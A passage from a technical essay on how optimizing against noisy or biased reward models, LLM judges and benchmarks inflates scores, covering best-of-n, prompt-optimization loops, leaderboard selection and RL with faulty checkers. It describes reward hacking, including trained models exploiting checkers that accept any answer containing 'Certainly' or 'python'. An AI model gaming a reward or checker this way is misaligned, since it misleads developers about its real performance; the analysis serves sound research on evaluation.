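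In this model, true value rises with $n$ however bad the reward model is. With $s=1$ and $e=10$, the reward model overstates the value of the highest-scoring of 1,024 answers by 32 points, but that answer is still 0.32 points better than an average one. A developer who relied on the score would expect a hundred times the real improvement.

Perfect selection would gain $m_n s$. By the same formula, selecting on the score gains a fraction $s/\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$ of that, which is the correlation between score and true value. In the example with $s=4$ and $e=3$, the correlation is 0.8, so best-of-n obtains 80% of the possible gain at every $n$.

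### A judge with good-looking scores

The relevant correlation is among answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how misleading the overall correlation can be. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers, mostly from different models or system prompts. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores supplied with the dataset.

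The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts. If the judge and the reference agree that all answers to some prompt are poor, the overall correlation rises, but this doesn't help in choosing among those answers. The normal model predicts that a correlation of 0.27 should yield about 27% of the possible improvement. The judge's choices achieved 21.0%, and they matched the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

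Ties account for much of the loss. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score in 67% of comparisons. Landesberg then asked the same judge to compare answers directly, on 7,000 pairs. The share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement that selection achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Those figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. But the judge could often tell apart answers that it had scored the same when rating them separately. It chose correctly on 78.5% of the 3,662 pairs where its separate scores were tied but the reference scores were not.

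Scoring the answers again with the same judge and format would probably reproduce most of these ties, so they count as systematic error. The main test covered only $n=4$, where the judge's choices were still better than random. It is therefore evidence that selection can bring little improvement even when the overall correlation is fairly good, but not that more sampling makes answers worse.

### What a fall in true value requires

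An inaccurate reward model does not by itself make true value fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true value plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n always returns the best answer in the sample.

Gui and colleagues work out the general condition. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true value of answers at percentile $u$ of the proxy score. The expected true value of the winner is

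$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du,$$

and one further sample changes it by

$$V_{n+1}-V_n = \int_0^1 u^n(1-u)\,dQ(u).$$

The factor $u^n(1-u)$ is the probability that the first $n$ answers all lie below percentile $u$ and the next one lies above it. It is never negative, so if $Q$ never falls, neither does $V_n$. True value can decline with $n$ only if higher-scoring answers are worse on average over some range of scores.

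If the error is normal and independent of the true value, the average true value never falls as the score rises. Its slope against the score is the variance of true value among answers with that score, divided by the error variance $e^2$, and a variance is never negative. This holds even if the true values are not normally distributed. Gui and colleagues prove that the average also never falls for any independent error whose density has a concave logarithm, a class that includes the normal and Laplace distributions.

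A fall therefore needs heavier tails, as in Kwa and Thomas's model, or an error related to the quality of the answer. The relation can be as simple as a larger spread among wrong answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* found signs of this in real data, using six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem and language model pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers' scores often varied more.

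Accuracy can rise at small $n$ and fall at larger $n$, so a test of only small values can miss the decline. Suppose a fraction $p$ of answers is correct, and a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one with probability $q$. Going from one sample to two changes accuracy by $p(1-p)(2q-1)$, which is positive whenever the reward model ranks such pairs better than chance. With more samples, the outcome depends increasingly on the highest scores, where wrong answers can dominate if their scores vary more.

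*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point where the decline begins. Beyond it, the proxy score and the KL divergence continue to rise while true value falls. The paper's theorem states that any bounded true value must follow one of four curves: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, or steady decline.

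That is too strong. Suppose that the only correct answers are those between the 30th and 90th percentiles of the score and those in the top 0.01%. Best-of-n then returns a correct answer with probability

$$0.9^n - 0.3^n + 1 - 0.9999^n.$$

Accuracy rises from 60% for one sample to 72% for two, falls to 1% for a hundred, and rises again to almost 100% for a hundred thousand. The error in the proof is applying a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with $n$. Gui and colleagues prove the correct version, in which $V_n$ can have no more turning points than $Q$. There is at most one hacking threshold if the average true value changes direction at most once as the score rises, which may often be the case but has to be checked.

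### How large the loss can be

The normal model is optimistic compared with the worst case. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the reward model has root-mean-square error $e$ on answers from the reference distribution. Best-of-n makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely, so the winner's average squared error is at most $ne^2$, and its average error is at most $e\sqrt n$. For $n=1{,}024$ this bound is $32e$, about ten times the $3.25e$ expected when the answers are equally good and their errors are independent and normal.

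Errors this large occur only when the reward model is accurate on nearly all answers and badly wrong on a few. Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1, and one answer in 1,000 is worthless but contains something that makes the reward model give it the top score of 1. All other scores are correct and below 1. The root-mean-square error is only 0.03, and a single sample is almost never one of the worthless answers. But the best of 1,000 samples is one of them 63% of the time.

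Huang and colleagues compare best-of-n with a target distribution of answers, which might for example contain only correct ones. The shortfall in expected true value, or regret, is at most of order

$$\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/e)}{n} + e\sqrt n,$$

where $R$ is the largest possible true value and $C$ is the same coverage coefficient as in Jain and colleagues' theorem. The first term shrinks as $n$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates. Leaving out constants and logarithms, with $R=1$, $C=2$ and $e=0.01$, the total is smallest at about 54 samples, where it is 0.11.

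Huang and colleagues also prove that for some reward models the regret really is of order $e\sqrt n$, apart from logarithmic factors, so a better analysis could not improve the bound by much. Whatever $n$ the developer chooses, there are cases in which the regret is at least of order $e^{2/3}$, while the best possible algorithm achieves order $e$ when $C$ is fixed. If $e$ is 0.001, then $e^{2/3}$ is 0.01, which is ten times larger.

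Best-of-n does much better when no answer is far more likely under the target than under the reference distribution. This holds for questions with right and wrong answers, if the model is right reasonably often and the target is the reference distribution with wrong answers removed. With a well-chosen $n$, the regret is then also of order $e$, apart from a logarithmic factor. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) applies a similar analysis to win rates instead of average true value. Its bound has one term for good answers missing from the sample and another, which grows with $n$, for disagreement between the reward model and the truth.

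These are upper limits and worst cases. They show that true value can collapse as $n$ grows, but whether it does depends on the reward model.

### Early measurements at OpenAI

OpenAI published the first careful measurements in a 2022 blog post on Goodhart's law, using WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by browsing the web. People preferred its answers noticeably more often when the best of four was chosen, and the best of 64 outperformed a model trained by reinforcement learning. The formula gives 3.2 nats for 64 samples. In tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning had typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. Reaching 10 nats with best-of-n would take around 60,000 samples.

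The post also describes how to measure the average result of best-of-n for every $n$ up to $N$ from a single pool of $N$ answers. The answer ranked $j$-th from the bottom wins in $\binom{j-1}{n-1}$ of the $\binom{N}{n}$ possible samples of size $n$, so weighting each answer's true value by its share of wins gives the average for that $n$. OpenAI treated human preferences as the true objective and set aside whether people prefer the right things, so these measurements could not detect systematic errors in those preferences.

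Human judgments are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, this model labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored those answers with the gold model.

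As $n$ increased, the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

$$\text{gold score} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

which peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, for instance, the peak would come at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. They chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 samples and then tested it on up to 60,000, where it predicted the results well.

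The normal model explains the $\alpha$ term. The expected maximum $m_n$ is roughly proportional to $d$, so with independent normal error the gold score would rise almost linearly with $d$. Gao and colleagues derive the same split between gain and error and conclude that it can't produce the decline they observed. They attribute the $\beta$ term mainly to strong selection favouring answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model might keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after extra length stopped helping. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

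Larger proxies and more training data both led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. The gold model's labels contain no mistakes, so the proxy's error must come from elsewhere. Part of it depends on which comparisons were in the training set and is therefore noise. Another part comes from the proxy's limited size or the way it generalizes, and would recur with fresh comparisons. Separating the two parts would require training many proxies on independent sets of comparisons and checking which errors they share. The design also leaves out any difference between the gold model and what people want.

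Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare selection pressure across methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. They also warned that their curves might not hold for more capable models that deliberately manipulate the reward model.

### Later tests

Huang and colleagues used questions with checkable answers instead of a gold model. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and selected among 8,192 at a time. They tested 44 combinations of four language models, four public reward models and up to three sets of mathematics and science questions. Best-of-n answers were more accurate than unselected ones in 35 of those combinations.

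All nine losses involved OASST, the smallest of the four reward models. On grade-school mathematics problems answered by Mistral-7B, selecting with OASST lowered accuracy by 12% of its original level, while the other three raised it by 22% to 64%. On harder mathematics problems, OASST lowered accuracy by 20%, and the best reward model more than doubled it. In several cases with OASST, accuracy first rose and then fell as $n$ increased.

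Huang and colleagues averaged over many random subsets of the answers, so an unlucky sample does not explain the losses. Errors in the reward model caused them, but the experiment can't show whether a second reward model, trained the same way on new human judgments, would have made the same errors.

Khalaf and colleagues built the decline into their experiment so that its cause was known. They took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and set the true value equal to the proxy score, except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. This error is purely systematic, and it affects more of the winners as $n$ grows. If the reversal covers the top 5% of answers, a single draw lands there 5% of the time, but the best of 50 does so 92% of the time. In their experiment, softmax selection with a well-chosen temperature gave about 10% more true value than plain best-of-n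 from around 50 samples onward.

Their second experiment was closer to practice. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, in some cases after flipping 25% of the labels at random. The flips simulate disagreement among annotators and would differ in a fresh dataset, so they add noise in the strict sense. Each proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies trained on flipped labels, true value rose and then fell as n increased, while others disagreed with the true value so badly that it was best not to select at all. These proxies were also very small, so the flipped labels were not the only source of error.

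To find the hacking threshold, Khalaf and colleagues need true values for a sample of answers. Proxy scores alone are not enough, because $Q$ describes how true value varies with the score.

Gui and colleagues came closest to isolating a cause. They had a language model write 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, then scored those answers several times with the same reward model, changing only the input format. When the input contained both question and answer, accuracy was highest at $n=64$ and showed no statistically clear decline afterwards. When it contained only the answer, accuracy peaked at $n=4$ and was 6.0 percentage points lower at $n=256$ (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8).

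When they hid the question's text but kept the usual structure of a conversation, the clear decline disappeared, so the missing question was not the whole explanation. The unfamiliar format was probably an important cause. The answers and the reward model were the same throughout, so neither unlucky sampling nor a different set of human judgments can explain the change. An error of this kind would persist if someone drew new answers and scored them in the same format.

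In Gui and colleagues' larger test, selection failed in a few cases on programming problems. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy was highest at $n=2$ and fell by 5.9 percentage points by $n=32$. With three other reward models, accuracy was highest at $n=1$, so any selection lowered it.

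## What happens when the same evaluation is used again and again

Best-of-n sampling makes one choice, but developers often use the same test many times. They change a system, score it, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat. Each decision can use a little more information about the test's noise, so the score can increasingly overstate the system's performance. Studies of self-improving language models and public leaderboards show how large this overstatement gets in practice.

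### A model that rewrites its own instructions

In the main experiment of Hu and Tang, a language model starts with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each round it receives its current instruction, called the incumbent, along with four of its own mistakes, and writes four new versions. A program scores these on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items and adopts the best one if it beats the incumbent. All 20 rounds use the same selection set. The mistakes come from a separate pool, so the selection set affects the loop only by determining which instruction the program adopts. Hu and Tang also score the incumbent on 600 held-out items that play no part in the loop.

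The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). A model with 1.5 billion parameters did all three tasks and one with 7 billion did TREC, with eight runs for each size of selection set. The table gives the inflation in percentage points. Inflation is the incumbent's selection-set score minus its held-out accuracy, minus the same difference for the starting instruction.

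| Selection items | Inflation, rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Square-root law | Information bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 ± 1.7 | 13.6 | 55 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 ± 1.1 | 6.8 | 33 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 ± 0.6 | 3.4 | 18 |

Under the square-root law, inflation halves from its 16-item figure each time the number of items quadruples, as the bound would if the information usage stayed the same. The law fits well from 16 to 64 items, but inflation falls faster than this from 64 to 256. Inflation also fell faster in an earlier, exploratory set of runs, from 16.5 to 2.5 points between 16 and 256 items, a factor of 6.6 instead of 4. This is probably because real differences settle more of the decisions when there are more items, so the choices depend less on noise.

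The information bound in the last column comes from counting decisions. Each round has five possible outcomes, four new versions or no change, so its outcome carries at most $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats. By the chain rule, 20 rounds carry at most 32 nats, which for 16 items gives a useless bound of 100 points. But most rounds change nothing. The 32 runs with 16 items adopted 69 new versions in total, about two per run. Such predictable decisions have low entropy, and accounting for this reduces the limit to 9.8 nats and the bound to 55 points.

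This bound is still four times the measured inflation, and with 256 items it is eleven times the measured inflation. The count includes every decision, whether noise or real merit determined the outcome. The runs with 256 items adopted 150 new versions, more than twice as many as the runs with 16, yet had an eighth of the inflation.

### How a lucky score blocks later changes

With 16 items, more than half of the eventual inflation occurs in the first three rounds. It then slows, partly because a lucky incumbent is hard to replace. Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 50%, but it happened to get 10 of the 16 items right. A new version with a true accuracy of 60% needs 11 correct answers to replace it. If the two versions' errors are independent, this happens 33% of the time. If the incumbent had scored 8, the new version would replace it 72% of the time.

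Hu and Tang call this lock-in, and their data are consistent with it. With 16 items, changes adopted in the first round looked 9.1 points better than they were, close to the 9.0 their noise model predicts, though the predictions for individual settings were off by several points. Changes adopted later, which were compared with an incumbent chosen on the same items, looked only 5.2 points better than they were, while the model predicts 9.7 for a fresh set of items.

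It is less clear that lock-in does any harm. In runs where Hu and Tang scored every new version on held-out items, the share that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that beat it on the held-out items fell only from 50% to 16%, which suggests that the loop was missing improvements. But nearly all the late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error, so many of them may not be real.

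Lock-in may even help, because after the first rewrite most new versions are worse than the one they would replace (only 4% to 39% were better, depending on the setting). If each round uses fresh items, harmful changes keep getting new chances to score well by luck, and accuracy can drift downwards even though every adopted change shows a gain on the items used to test it. Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 items. With fresh items, the loop adopted 33 changes over three runs, compared with 16 when items were reused, and its true gain was 14.4 points rather than 21.3. The experiment was small, and the runs with fresh items also produced fewer usable candidates per round.

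### Which predictions failed

Of the five hypotheses Hu and Tang wrote down before the main study, the one about inflation had the most support. As the selection set grew from 16 to 256 items, the gap between the final selection-set score and held-out accuracy shrank by about 15 points in three settings and by 10.5 points on Banking77, where the change just missed statistical significance ($p = 0.058$).

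The hypothesis that larger selection sets give larger true gains held only on TREC, where the gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 ± 2.2 points. The other three hypotheses failed:

- Loops with 16 items did not clearly damage performance on Banking77, as exploratory runs had suggested. They ended 0.6 ± 0.7 points below the starting instruction, while their selection-set scores rose by 12.5.
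- A Bayesian acceptance rule, calibrated on earlier runs, ended 2.1 ± 1.1 points below the simple rule of keeping whatever scores better.
- A rule that chose the winner on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 ± 1.2 points below the simple rule.

Both alternative rules used 16 items in these comparisons, so the second had only eight for choosing and eight for confirming. It also reused the confirmation items in every round.

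Reported gains are even more misleading when the starting instruction is already good. When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from such an instruction, the reported gains in loops with 16 items were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

Longer searches with GEPA had a similar result. With 16 validation items, increasing the number of evaluations from 1,000 to 2,250 in new runs raised the reported gain on TREC from 38.8 points to 45.0, but the real gain stayed at about 19. The longer runs ended with 91 candidate programs. Hu and Tang's formula predicts an overstatement of 14.1 points from choosing among that many, but the actual overstatement was 26.5. The final number of candidates doesn't account for earlier selection, when validation scores had already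 influenced which programs GEPA developed further.

### The top of a leaderboard

A public leaderboard also reuses one set of tasks for every model that enters. Xu and colleagues estimated that the top score on SWE-bench Verified is overstated by 0.9 points. They drew 268 tasks at random, with replacement, from the benchmark's 500 and ranked all 173 models on that sample. They then compared the winner's score on the sample with its score on all 500 tasks. To get the estimate, they averaged this difference over 5,000 samples and scaled it down to the noise level of the full benchmark.

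The 0.9 figure is an average over the positions the two tied leaders occupy. For first place alone, the estimate is 1.12 points, or 1.91 with much smaller samples. Xu and colleagues also simulated similar benchmarks with known true values, in which the winner's score was 1.41 points too high. A range of one to two points therefore seems fair.

The crude information bound is much higher. A pass rate over 500 independent tasks has a sub-Gaussian parameter of at most 2.24 points, and a choice among 173 models uses at most $\log 173$, or 5.15 nats, so

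$$2.24\sqrt{2 \times 5.15} \approx 7.2 \text{ points}.$$

Most of the 173 models had no real chance of coming first, so the entropy of the winner gives a tighter bound. In the resampling, the top three entries came first 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of the time, which leaves 14.1% for everyone else. Xu and colleagues group 13 models into a leading tier whose order the benchmark can't determine. If the other ten models in that tier share the 14.1% equally, the entropy is 1.67 nats and the bound is 4.1 points. If all 170 other models share it equally, the bound is 4.6 points. These are rough estimates, because the chances come from resampling the observed results.

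Real differences between the models therefore lower the bound from about 7 points to about 4. Correlated errors explain part of what remains, because the bound includes all the noise that the models share. In the statistical model that Xu and colleagues fitted for their simulation, direct calculation gives a correlation of about 0.47 between the results of two entries near 79% on the same task. Removing the shared noise would lower the bound to roughly 3 points. The rest comes from slack in the inequality and from a value of $\sigma$ that allows for the noisiest possible pass rate.

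Adding tasks reduces the overstatement of the first-place score only slowly. Using the square-root law, Xu and colleagues estimate that getting it down to half a point would take about 2,500 tasks.

The correction applies to a fixed set of models that each enter once, so it does not cover developers who try many versions on the public tasks and submit only the best. If each of the 173 entries were the best of ten versions fixed in advance, the count would rise to 1,730 and the crude bound to only 8.6 points. Developers who learn from each attempt before making the next can use more information than those who fix their versions in advance.

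### Choosing among private variants

Hidden attempts have been documented on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. The operators convert the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies were testing many unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena without having to publish the results. The researchers counted 27 from Meta before its Llama 4 release, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

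How much a company gains this way is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper gives it as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the size of the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of variance. LMArena's own simulation gave about 11 points after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes. LMArena also said that any developer could test variants, as far as capacity allowed, and that the policy had been public since March 2024.

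Much of this disagreement is about which part of the gain to count. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, the variants differ in true rating, so part of the gain comes from finding a variant that voters really prefer. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates that part from luck, which it estimates by simulating identical variants. It argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

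The operators' 11 points is roughly consistent with the theory. A rating based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The best of 50 identical variants would then be rated about 14 points too high, and the information bound on this error is 18 points. The effect is larger with fewer votes. At 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 identical variants would be rated about 22 points too high. An error of that size is far short of 100 points, but it can still change the order of models with similar ratings.

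Singh and colleagues also tested this on the site itself. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names, and the copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The operators replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a company that publishes only the higher rating benefits from this noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that may reflect both luck and a real difference.

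Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting each company to, say, three private variants at a time. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several variants privately and withdraw them. But if a model was tested before release, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

### What fresh data fixes

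Even a small final check on fresh data is worthwhile because it removes, on average, the overstatement from noise, however long the search was. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the final incumbent on 64 items that the loop had never used. The check took 128 evaluations, while the search took 1,280 in a loop with 16 selection items. The check removed the average bias of 10.8 points in the loop's reported gain and cut the root-mean-square error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

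But the average true gain in those loops was only 6.2 points, so a check of this size often can't show whether a particular run made any progress. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. The items also stay fresh only until someone acts on the result. If a developer sees a disappointing score, changes the system and tests on the same items again, those items have become another selection set.

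Combining old data with new reduces the error due to luck but doesn't remove it. Suppose 3,000 votes collected before release make a model's rating 11 points too high, and another 2,000 arrive afterwards. A rating calculated from all 5,000 votes would still be about 6.6 points too high. A rating from the 2,000 new votes alone would have no such bias, but it would be noisier.

A fresh test also can't undo a bad choice. MIPROv2, another prompt optimizer that Hu and Tang tested, chose from nearly the same set of proposed instructions with 16 validation items as with 256. On TREC, the program it returned gained 5.8 points with 16 items and 11.4 with 256. Testing on held-out data would correctly measure the smaller gain, but would not recover the better program that the optimizer passed over.

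Systematic error also remains, because fresh data from the same source repeats it. Singh and colleagues trained a model on conversations from Chatbot Arena and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 similar prompts with a language model as judge. As the share of Arena conversations in the training data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Chatbot Arena's operators point out that ArenaHard involves no human votes, so the result may not carry over to the site's own ratings. But new prompts of the same kind, with the same judge, would probably show the same advantage.

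Something similar may have happened with human voters. The operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If that customization appeals to voters without making the answers more useful, new voters will reward it too, and collecting more votes won't correct the inflated rating.

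## Why a small information budget does not stop systematic error

The mutual-information bound limits only how far selection can exploit noise, so it does not protect against a bias that new voters would repeat. Such a bias can lead a chooser to pick the worst option on the list even when the choice uses no information about the noise.

### A score that always favours length

Suppose a reward model has no noise. Its score for each answer is the answer's true quality, from 0 to 10, plus one point for every 100 words. A 100-word answer of quality 9 scores 10, and a 2,000-word answer of quality 0 scores 20. The chooser takes the longer answer, and would do so every time she repeated the evaluation. Her choice has zero entropy, so the information usage is zero, and the bound correctly implies that noise adds nothing to the winner's score. That score is still 20 points too high, and the answer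 she chose is 9 points worse than the other one.

An answer that is $q$ points worse wins whenever it is more than $100q$ words longer. Without a cap on length, only the quality scale limits the loss. Selection is also worse than chance in this example, since a random pick between the two answers has an average quality of 4.5. Selection cannot do worse than chance when the error is independent of true value.

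Systematic error can even make the bound smaller. If one of the ten equal options with 3 points of noise has a fixed 12 points added to its score, it wins 98% of the time. The information usage then falls from 2.30 nats to 0.12, and the bound falls from 6.4 points to 1.5, but the overstatement rises from 4.6 points to about 12. An overrated option lowers the information usage just as a truly better one would, because the scores look the same in both cases.

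### Errors that follow a policy from prompt to prompt

Developers often choose between whole policies, which are rules for producing answers, such as trained language models. Suppose a developer scores each policy by its average reward on $N = 10{,}000$ prompts, and her selection uses 5 nats of information, as much as picking the best of 148 equally good policies. On each prompt, the score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.

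If the errors are independent from prompt to prompt, averaging divides $\sigma$ by 100, and the exploitable error is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10{,}000}}\sqrt{2 \times 5} \approx 0.03.$$

If each policy instead has the same error on every prompt, averaging achieves nothing, and the limit is

$$1 \times \sqrt{2 \times 5} \approx 3.2.$$

For the best of 148 equal policies, each with its own independent error, the actual figures are 0.026 and 2.6, so both limits are fairly tight.

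Even a small correlation between errors on different prompts can greatly raise the limit on how far selection can exploit them. If the errors on any two prompts have correlation $\rho$, the variance of a policy's average error over $N$ prompts is $\rho + (1-\rho)/N$. With $\rho = 0.01$, the limit is 0.32, ten times the figure for independent errors. Adding more prompts barely lowers this limit, because the variance cannot fall below $\rho$.

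Errors shared by all policies cancel when the policies are compared, as some did on SWE-bench Verified. The harmful errors affect only one policy and recur across prompts, such as extra credit for that policy's confident tone.

Even the limit of 3.2 applies only if a new evaluation would give each policy a new shared error. If the same errors would recur, the bound does not limit them.

The small figure also depends on 5 nats being the total for the whole policy. Developers usually measure KL divergence per response. At 5 nats per response, the total over 10,000 responses can reach 50,000 nats, and the bound is then $\sqrt{2 \times 50{,}000/10{,}000}$, or 3.2 again, even if the noise is independent. This applies to best-of-n sampling, which selects separately on every prompt and can exploit each prompt's own noise.

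### How random label mistakes become fixed

Training a reward model turns independent mistakes in the labels into errors that many prompts share. Suppose people on the whole have no preference between equally good answers with and without bullet points. A developer collects 100 comparisons between such answers, and the annotators happen to pick the one with bullet points 59 times. The Bradley–Terry score difference that best fits these choices is $\log(59/41)$, or 0.36, so the reward model adds 0.36 to every answer with bullet points. Scoring an answer again adds the same 0.36, and averaging over 10,000 prompts does not remove it.

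A reward model trained on another 100 comparisons would have a different error. Over many such retrainings, these errors average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Averaging ten reward models trained on separate sets of 100 comparisons cuts the standard deviation to about 0.06, as does training one model on all 1,000. The error therefore counts as noise, but it has the same effect as systematic error on an optimizer that uses only one finished reward model.

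If people really do pick bullet points 59% of the time regardless of quality, 100,000 comparisons still give 0.36, only more precisely.

Many small errors of this kind can add up. Suppose 100 features of style each have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the errors add. A policy that adopts whichever style the reward model favours on each feature scores 8 points higher, on every prompt, than one that picks styles at random. It needs one bit per feature, or 69 nats in total, and the information bound for 69 nats is 11.8 points.

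Wrong answer keys have a similar effect. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic checker marks a model's answers right or wrong, often by comparing them with a key, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in such checkers. In one of them, Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers in the key with the model's own wrong answers. Across five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points with 10% of the key replaced and 9.8 points with all of it replaced. A statistical correction for the error rate failed even when it used the true rate, and only rechecking the answers in the key worked.

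### What a limit on KL divergence can do

A good objection to the argument so far is that even a fixed error varies from one answer to the next. For example, a reward model that overrates length makes its largest errors on the longest answers. A developer who limits how far training can move the model from the reference distribution also limits how much more common those answers can become.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the inequality that makes this precise. Mroueh states it for rewards, but the proof uses only the tails of the function, so it applies equally to the proxy's error $e$. If $e$ is sub-Gaussian with parameter $s$ over answers from the reference distribution, then for any policy $\pi$

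$$\mathbf{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbf{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e] \;\le\; s\sqrt{2\,D(\pi\,\|\,\mathrm{ref})}.$$

The proof uses the same variational formula as Russo and Zou's, but the randomness comes from drawing different answers instead of repeating the evaluation. An answer's error can therefore be the same every time it is evaluated.

Suppose the reference model's answers vary in length with a standard deviation of 100 words, and the reward model overrates them by one point per 100 words. Then $s$ is 1 point, and under a limit of 5 nats per response, the average error can rise by at most 3.2 points. If lengths are normally distributed, a policy that makes each answer 316 words longer reaches this maximum.

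The guarantee covers only the change in error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* derives a version in which errors lie within a range of width $M$ and their average can change by at most $M\sqrt{D/2}$. It points out that this bound does not remove error already present under the reference distribution. Suppose 30% of the reference model's answers are wrong but accepted by the checker. A KL limit of 0.02 nats guarantees that this share stays below 40%, but even a limit of zero leaves it at 30%.

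Scoring more prompts does not tighten the guarantee either. Four times as many prompts would halve the bound if the noise were independent, but here $s$ describes how a fixed error varies across answers, which does not depend on the number of prompts. New labels reduce $s$ only to the extent that label noise caused it. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) separates the same two problems in its bounds on lost reward, with one part for the statistical difficulty of learning and another for a model that cannot represent the truth.

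A strict limit also restricts gains in true value, because the same inequality applies to them. If true value is sub-Gaussian with parameter $v$ under the reference distribution, training can raise it by at most $v\sqrt{2D}$. A limit of 0.005 nats therefore caps the rise in error at $0.1s$ and the rise in true value at $0.1v$. Mroueh notes that a better training algorithm cannot exceed this bound.

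The reply also holds only if the errors have light tails, because rare, huge errors can raise the average error a great deal while adding almost nothing to the KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues show that a limit on Rényi divergence can still give a guarantee for some heavy-tailed scores. If the proxy is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ on any answer, no KL limit is needed, because selection can raise the average error by at most $2\varepsilon$.

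### Training with random and systematic checker errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of random and systematic error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the right answer is easy to compute, and built mistakes into the checker, some random and others dependent on what the answer contained. The table shows the percentage of 500 new problems that each model solved in a single attempt. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%.

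| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the correct number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
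| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

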